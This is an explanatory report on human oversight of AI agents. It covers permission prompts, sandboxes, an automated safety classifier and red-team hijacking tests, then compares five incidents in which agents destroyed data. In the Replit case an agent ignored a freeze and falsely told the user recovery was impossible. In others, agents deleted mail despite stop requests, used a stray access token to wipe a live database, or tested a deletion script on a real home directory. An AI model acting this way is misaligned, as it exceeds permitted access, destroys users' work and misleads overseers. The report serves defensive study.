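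Earlier interviews with developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain how people check so much work in so little time. Salerno and colleagues report four forms of supervision from these interviews: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the work afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues report that the developers took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. The SWE-chat records and Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment show that both shortcuts can fail without any visible warning.

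### First-time users and the scrolling log

People without a programming background have more trouble following an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people who had never used an agent to think aloud while using OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent. Each person did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a holiday, making slides, or budgeting $2,000 for personal development.

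Manus displays a detailed log of every action alongside a live view of its computer. Some participants enjoyed watching, while others ignored pages of entries because they cared only about the result. Those who wanted to follow the work found it difficult because important steps looked the same as trivial ones, the text went by too fast, and entries such as "clicking element" meant little to them. One participant said, "It's just non-stop spewing." Another wondered whether turning off the log would make the agent faster.

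Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many did not recognise it as one. Operator often froze without a message when a website blocked it. Participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and kept rewording their instructions until the interviewer stepped in. A status indicator showing whether Operator was waiting or blocked by the website would have saved them this effort.

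Some participants asked for a pause or stop button. Manus already accepted new instructions while it was working, but people overlooked this or feared that a message would make it lose its progress. When Operator showed a "Take Over" button, users were supposed to sign in to a service and then hand control back, but some thought the agent was returning the whole job to them. A control that works in an engineering test may therefore do little for users who don't know what it does or are afraid to use it.

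Participants still rated both agents highly on a standard usability questionnaire, mostly in the range the researchers call good to excellent. This again shows that people can be satisfied with an agent while missing its failures. The simple tasks Shome and colleagues chose and the novelty of the agents may have raised the ratings. The products have changed since, and Operator no longer exists as a separate service.

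### The case for isolation and automated review

If people stop reading prompts, one remedy is to show them far fewer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that the operating system enforces. The agent can change files only in its working directory and can reach the internet only through a separate program that connects it to approved servers. It can run commands within these limits without asking, but the user gets a prompt if it tries to go beyond them.

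Sandboxing limits an agent's access to the network and to files, and each limit depends on the other. An agent with open internet access could send out any secret it can read, while one that can change files anywhere could alter the system and escape the network restriction. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%, and the remaining prompts would be more likely to concern something unusual.

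The 84% figure refers to prompts and doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from deleting the user's work inside the permitted directory, or from sending the wrong message through a server the user has approved. It protects best against actions the task never needs, and deny rules also worked best against such actions in Yan's experiment.

Automated review covers some of the remaining actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model called the classifier checks actions that simpler rules have not allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could make a dangerous command look safe, or the results of tool calls, where attackers can hide instructions. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first flagged. After three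 blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. That leaves 116 that it missed, of which the testers refused only six (about 5%). Having the same testers review everything the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little protection.

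The classifier is less reliable at catching less obvious dangers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For instance, it might take "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

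Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users had chosen the mode themselves, and a language model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, the auto mode figure would also fall if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if the agent did just as much damage.

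Outside tests give limited support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions and had no success against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But these attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds.

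Other companies use similar layers. Cursor reports that only a small share of its agent's actions reach a classifier, because lists of allowed commands and a sandbox handle many of them first. Its developers run each test case several times to find cases that the classifier sometimes allows and sometimes blocks.

### The case for keeping people involved

Mitchell and colleagues agree that constant prompts wear people out, but they object that taking people out of routine decisions can leave them unable to make the difficult ones. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, although they still have to take over when it fails. If a classifier handles 99 decisions out of 100, the user may face the remaining one without knowing how the agent got there.

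In some research, long use of automation or AI was associated with weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt distant from the code they had to review and found it hard to locate even simple problems. Experienced developers can also run into trouble when they use an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Much of this evidence concerns automation or AI other than software agents, and the interviews had no comparison group, so neither shows how much skill people would keep if an agent asked for approval more often.

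Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also affect the models themselves. Developers often train language models on human feedback, and if that feedback included careless approvals, a model could learn to repeat actions that nobody had properly judged. Salerno and colleagues have a related concern about permission systems that learn from past decisions, since repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference.

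Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester study supports this, because someone who refuses 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts is getting little practice in judgement. Anthropic also cites the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users stay involved, but this is weaker evidence because the usage data don't show how many errors these users miss.

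Mitchell and colleagues want developers to interrupt people at carefully chosen points rather than add more of the current prompts. Developers would also help people regain an overview of the agent's work, and organisations would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate supervisors and preserve the skills that supervision needs. These proposals are compatible with a sandbox and a classifier. It is still disputed whether people will be able to make the few decisions left to them well.

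The evidence so far favours automated checks over frequent prompts for routine commands. We don't yet know how well users will handle the cases referred to them after a year of seeing hardly any. Researchers could find out by following users for months and occasionally showing them a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did with its testers. They should test only people who have agreed to it, and include cases that are difficult for the classifier.

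### Reviewing actions in batches

Batch review, in which the user examines a plan or a group of pending actions together, is a possible compromise. People seem more willing to challenge a plan than a single command. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Users reviewing a plan are therefore judging the part of the job they already think about.

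Users may reject a safe plan because they have thought of a better approach or forgot to mention something. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans almost as readily as good ones, and editing sometimes made a plan worse.

When people leave all review to the end, a lot of work can pile up. In Jellyfish Research's data, long turns with little supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code, which few people could read carefully in one sitting.

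Batches probably work best for actions that can wait and that a user can judge quickly. A mail agent could save 30 replies as drafts during the day and present them in the evening. At ten seconds each, reading them would take five minutes and interrupt the user once instead of 30 times. The agent could put messages with attachments or to new recipients first, while the user is still fresh. If it also offered a button to send all 30 without reading them, many users would probably press it.

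## Incident reports: which controls held when agents destroyed data

In the five incidents described here, agents ran destructive commands, whereas the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved never ran. People lost mail, databases and whole folders of files, in some cases only for a few days. The accounts vary in quality, and most come from the people affected.

### Replit: a working undo function and a false report

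Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's programming agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent still ran destructive commands and deleted a database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

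The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Replit also used the same database for testing and for the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the agent had access to the real records throughout.

Replit's checkpoints included the database, and they still worked. But the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried rollback anyway and got his data back. Lemkin had noticed the loss and the software could reverse it, but the false message could have stopped him from trying. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that rollback covered database changes.

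A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim, and that Replit now makes the agent search the documentation. This should improve its answers, but a restore button next to the missing data would not depend on the model.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a post-mortem, according to NDTV. The company also began separating test and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development do not directly modify a published app's live data. SaaStr welcomed the separation but still saw no way to enforce a freeze.

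Both sides agree on the deletion and recovery, which makes this one of the better-sourced cases. But The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it considers "production" a grand term for such a new project.

### OpenClaw: stop messages that did not stop the agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026, she connected it to her real inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but the agent deleted more than 200 messages.

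Yue could see this happening on her phone. A screenshot she posted, which Willison (2026) describes, shows the agent's commands in the chat between her attempts to stop it. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut it down.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue attributed the deletions to context compaction. When an agent's context grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave out an instruction. If Yue is right, weeks of testing on a small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it occurs only when there is a lot of mail.

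OpenClaw had a stop command, but it responded only to certain phrases. 3DTested's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" would have worked. A test version numbered 24 February added phrases such as "please stop" and allowed punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my mail" would presumably reach the model as ordinary text. People in a panic may not remember the right wording, so a stop button in the chat would be more dependable.

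Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her mail but not to delete it. Without permission to delete, it could have lost her instruction and still done no damage. Yan cites the incident as a sign that an instruction is not necessarily enforced and that human intervention may come too late.

The evidence is Yue's posts and screenshots, which are first-hand but show only part of the run. The lasting loss may have been small, since people can usually restore messages from the trash.

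### PocketOS: a deletion that took nine seconds

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

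1. The agent found that some login credentials did not match, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
2. It looked for an access token, a stored key that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete data.
3. It sent Railway one request, which deleted the live database and its volume-level backups. This took nine seconds.

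The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports.

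*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. When a user deleted a volume through Railway's website, the deletion took effect after 48 hours, and the user could cancel it until then. Deletions through the API, the interface for other programs, took effect immediately. An earlier post by Abdelwahab shows the code for the delay, which calculates a future deletion time. So Railway had already built suitable protection, but only for the interface that people normally use. After the incident, it extended the delay to the API and to the backups.

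Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the user, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about what tokens could do. Crane says every token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one project, but that the website did not make this option obvious. Even that limit might not have protected the database, because a token for managing the live app's domains would have needed access to the project that also contained the app's database.

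When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this the agent "on the record", but a self-report written afterwards is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The reply does support his point that the rules were only instructions, and he concludes that tokens and the API should enforce the limits.

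Software that enforces limits can also have bugs. Cursor markets Plan Mode as restricting agents to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane recounts that in December 2025, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode was enforced. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands.

### A Windows project: version history among the deleted files

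In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had destroyed a project for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had asked the agent to carry out 11 repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

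The agent wrote a script to clear out the old mirror. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script's safeguard for linked folders did not cover the folders nested below them. The script removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live ones.

The developer used Git, but the script also deleted its stored history, which was in the same project folder. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the contents. He admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly. An online copy there might have saved his work. Commenters suggested file recovery software and Windows's shadow copies, but neither article reports that he got anything back.

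The agent's candid report began, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something," and went on to describe the damage. A quick warning can help even without a backup, because continuing to use the computer may overwrite deleted files that recovery software could otherwise find.

This is the weakest of the five accounts. It rests on one person's since-deleted Reddit post. The articles also disagree about some of the other 7,332 files. According to the first, these were due for deletion anyway, but according to the second, the agent had copied them from an older mirror.

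### Guillemot's home directory: a safety test on real files

In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer, wanted to stop agents from filling his disk with temporary files. In his thread *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), he says he asked Anthropic's model Fable to build a system that would clear these files automatically. When he complained that the resulting script seemed too complicated, Fable started a review he had not requested. The review twice triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, which moved the work first to the model Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

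Opus 4.8 detected that a link in the temporary folder could cause the script to delete files elsewhere, much as the junctions did on the Windows computer. It wrote a "safe" deletion script and tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory. Guillemot says only that the script didn't work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late. In either version, a dummy folder in a disposable environment would have tested the script just as well.

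Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed, because Fable might have caught the mistake. This is possible but untested, and similar accidents have happened without a switch. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who investigated a "handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to change the variable that holds the home directory's location to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. The users had usually given the agent full access and turned off both the sandbox and automated review.

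Guillemot recovered most of his data. Many files were on GitHub, and fragments of others survived in other working copies, in the Nix package manager's storage, and in the logs of his agent sessions. He used Codex to piece the fragments together. Session logs often contain the text of files an agent has read or written, so they can serve as a backup, but they can't replace a real one because they contain nothing from files that no agent opened.

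### The five cases compared

| Case | What failed | What held | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Instruction to freeze changes, agent's advice on recovery | Checkpoints | Data restored | Statements from both companies |
| OpenClaw | Instruction to wait, stop messages | Live view of commands, shutdown at the computer | More than 200 messages deleted, recovery unclear | Yue's posts and screenshots |
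| PocketOS | Written rules, token limits, volume-level backups | Copies at Railway, other companies' records | Data restored after about three days | Detailed accounts from both companies |
| Windows project | Instruction to leave originals alone, script's safeguard, local Git history | Nothing reported | 48,218 live files lost | Press reports of a deleted post |
| Guillemot | Deletion script's protection, late stop | GitHub, scattered copies and session logs | Most data rebuilt | His own thread and a press report |

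Approval prompts might not have stopped the two deletion scripts, because a request to run a cleanup script looks routine. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks to scripts with known steps, because they behave predictably and can write an "undo file" describing the original state. This is good advice for scripts that someone has already tested, but a script that an agent has just written will repeat any mistakes in it just as predictably.

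### Damage faster than a person can react

The experiments with planted errors mostly tested whether people noticed subtle mistakes. In these incidents, the damage was obvious, but people had too little time to stop it.

The script on the Windows computer deleted about 540 files per second. If the developer had stopped it after 15 seconds, it would have deleted about 8,000 files, assuming a steady rate. He would still have saved most of the files, but only if he had been watching the last of 11 jobs at the right moment.

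At PocketOS, a stop button would not have helped once the agent had sent its single request. A 48-hour delay like the one on the website would have been far more useful, because Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes.

Software could also pause after an unusually large number of deletions. A limit of 100 would have stopped the Windows script in about a fifth of a second and interrupted the agent in Yue's mailbox before it deleted half the messages. But a limit on the number of requests would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because one request erased everything. The software has to check how much data each request would destroy.

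Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't do this, because an agent can type a name. A code sent to the owner's phone is safer if the agent can't read messages on that phone.

### Copies the agent cannot reach

Rollback needs a saved copy that survives the mistake. A user can check this by asking whether the agent could delete the copy using any passwords and tokens it might find. The Windows project's Git history failed this test because it was in the same folder as the project. At PocketOS, the same request affected both the database and its volume-level backups. Replit's checkpoints survived, but the agent may still have been able to delete them.

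An agent may be able to damage an online copy too. If it can upload changes to GitHub, its login may also let it overwrite the history there. It is safer to have a separate program collect the backups, using credentials that the agent can't access, and keep old versions for a fixed time. Otherwise, a new backup may overwrite the last good version with damaged data.

Keeping copies with a single provider carries a similar risk even without agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that an Australian fund with $124 billion would have lost all the data it stored with Google Cloud if it had not kept a backup with another company. Google's copies in different regions did not protect the data from the deletion.

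The age of a backup also affects how much work is lost. With a nightly backup, a user loses up to a day's work. Crane's three-month-old copy was missing thousands of hours of bookings. Restoring better data later can create more work, because people may have made new entries in the old version by then, and someone has to combine the two.

### Should the users have kept backups?

Many readers blamed the users. TechRadar reports that Reddit users generally agreed the Windows developer had ignored basic practice. A reader of Tom's Hardware called Guillemot's lack of a backup "inexcusable". In the Railway support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would change its systems, and someone replied that customers would be fine if they didn't leave their key in a random file.

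This criticism is partly justified. An up-to-date copy on GitHub would probably have saved most of the Windows project, and a daily backup would have limited Guillemot's loss to about a day's work. Both are cheap and also protect against theft and broken disks. Some users accept part of the blame. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

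The advice to keep backups doesn't fit all the cases. Crane thought he had recent ones. Railway's documentation did warn that deleting the original also deletes its backups, and he could have tested a restore, but a customer who sees a feature called "backups" has little reason to suspect this. Lemkin had working checkpoints but nearly failed to use them because of what the agent told him. Backups also can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

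Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such incidents are failures of the tools and that it is too easy to sneer at the developer. He was writing for Prisma, which makes database software and so has an interest in the argument. But the changes Railway and Replit made afterwards support him. Railway changed one deletion function and protected all its customers, including those who had never read the warning. Replit separated test and live databases by default.

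Whether a user was careless does not determine who can best prevent the next accident. Only the owner of a home directory can make sure it has a backup. A hosting company is better placed to delay deletions and issue tokens with narrow permissions. Companies should also plan for the many users who turn protection off.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Incidents become news when controls fail, so news of incidents doesn't show how often controls work. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 destructive commands and a sandbox blocks 990 of them. The other ten cause damage, and five of the victims write popular posts. Anyone who reads only those posts sees five failures and none of the 990 blocked commands. If the sandbox had blocked only 500 commands, there might still have been five popular posts, and readers could not tell from them that it was less effective.

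For the same reason, the five cases can't show which agent is most dangerous. Anthropic's models were involved in at least four of them, since The Stack reports that Replit's agent also used Claude, but this could just reflect how many programmers use Claude. OpenAI's "handful of reports" is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions could have gone wrong in the same way.

News coverage also favors incidents that make good stories. Fortune (2026) wrote that Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and her work on AI safety added to the interest. An agent that archives the only notice of a hearing attracts no such attention, and the user may never find out. News reports therefore overrepresent sudden, obvious losses and underrepresent the kinds of errors that participants missed in experiments.

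Early posts can exaggerate the final loss or blame the wrong program. Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, and it had more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Another developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing his uncommitted changes, then discovered that a tool he had built was erasing them.

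Hosting companies could provide better figures. Railway, for instance, could count how many deletion requests come from agents and how often customers cancel them within 48 hours. Each cancellation would be a case in which undo worked, and hardly any would appear in the news.
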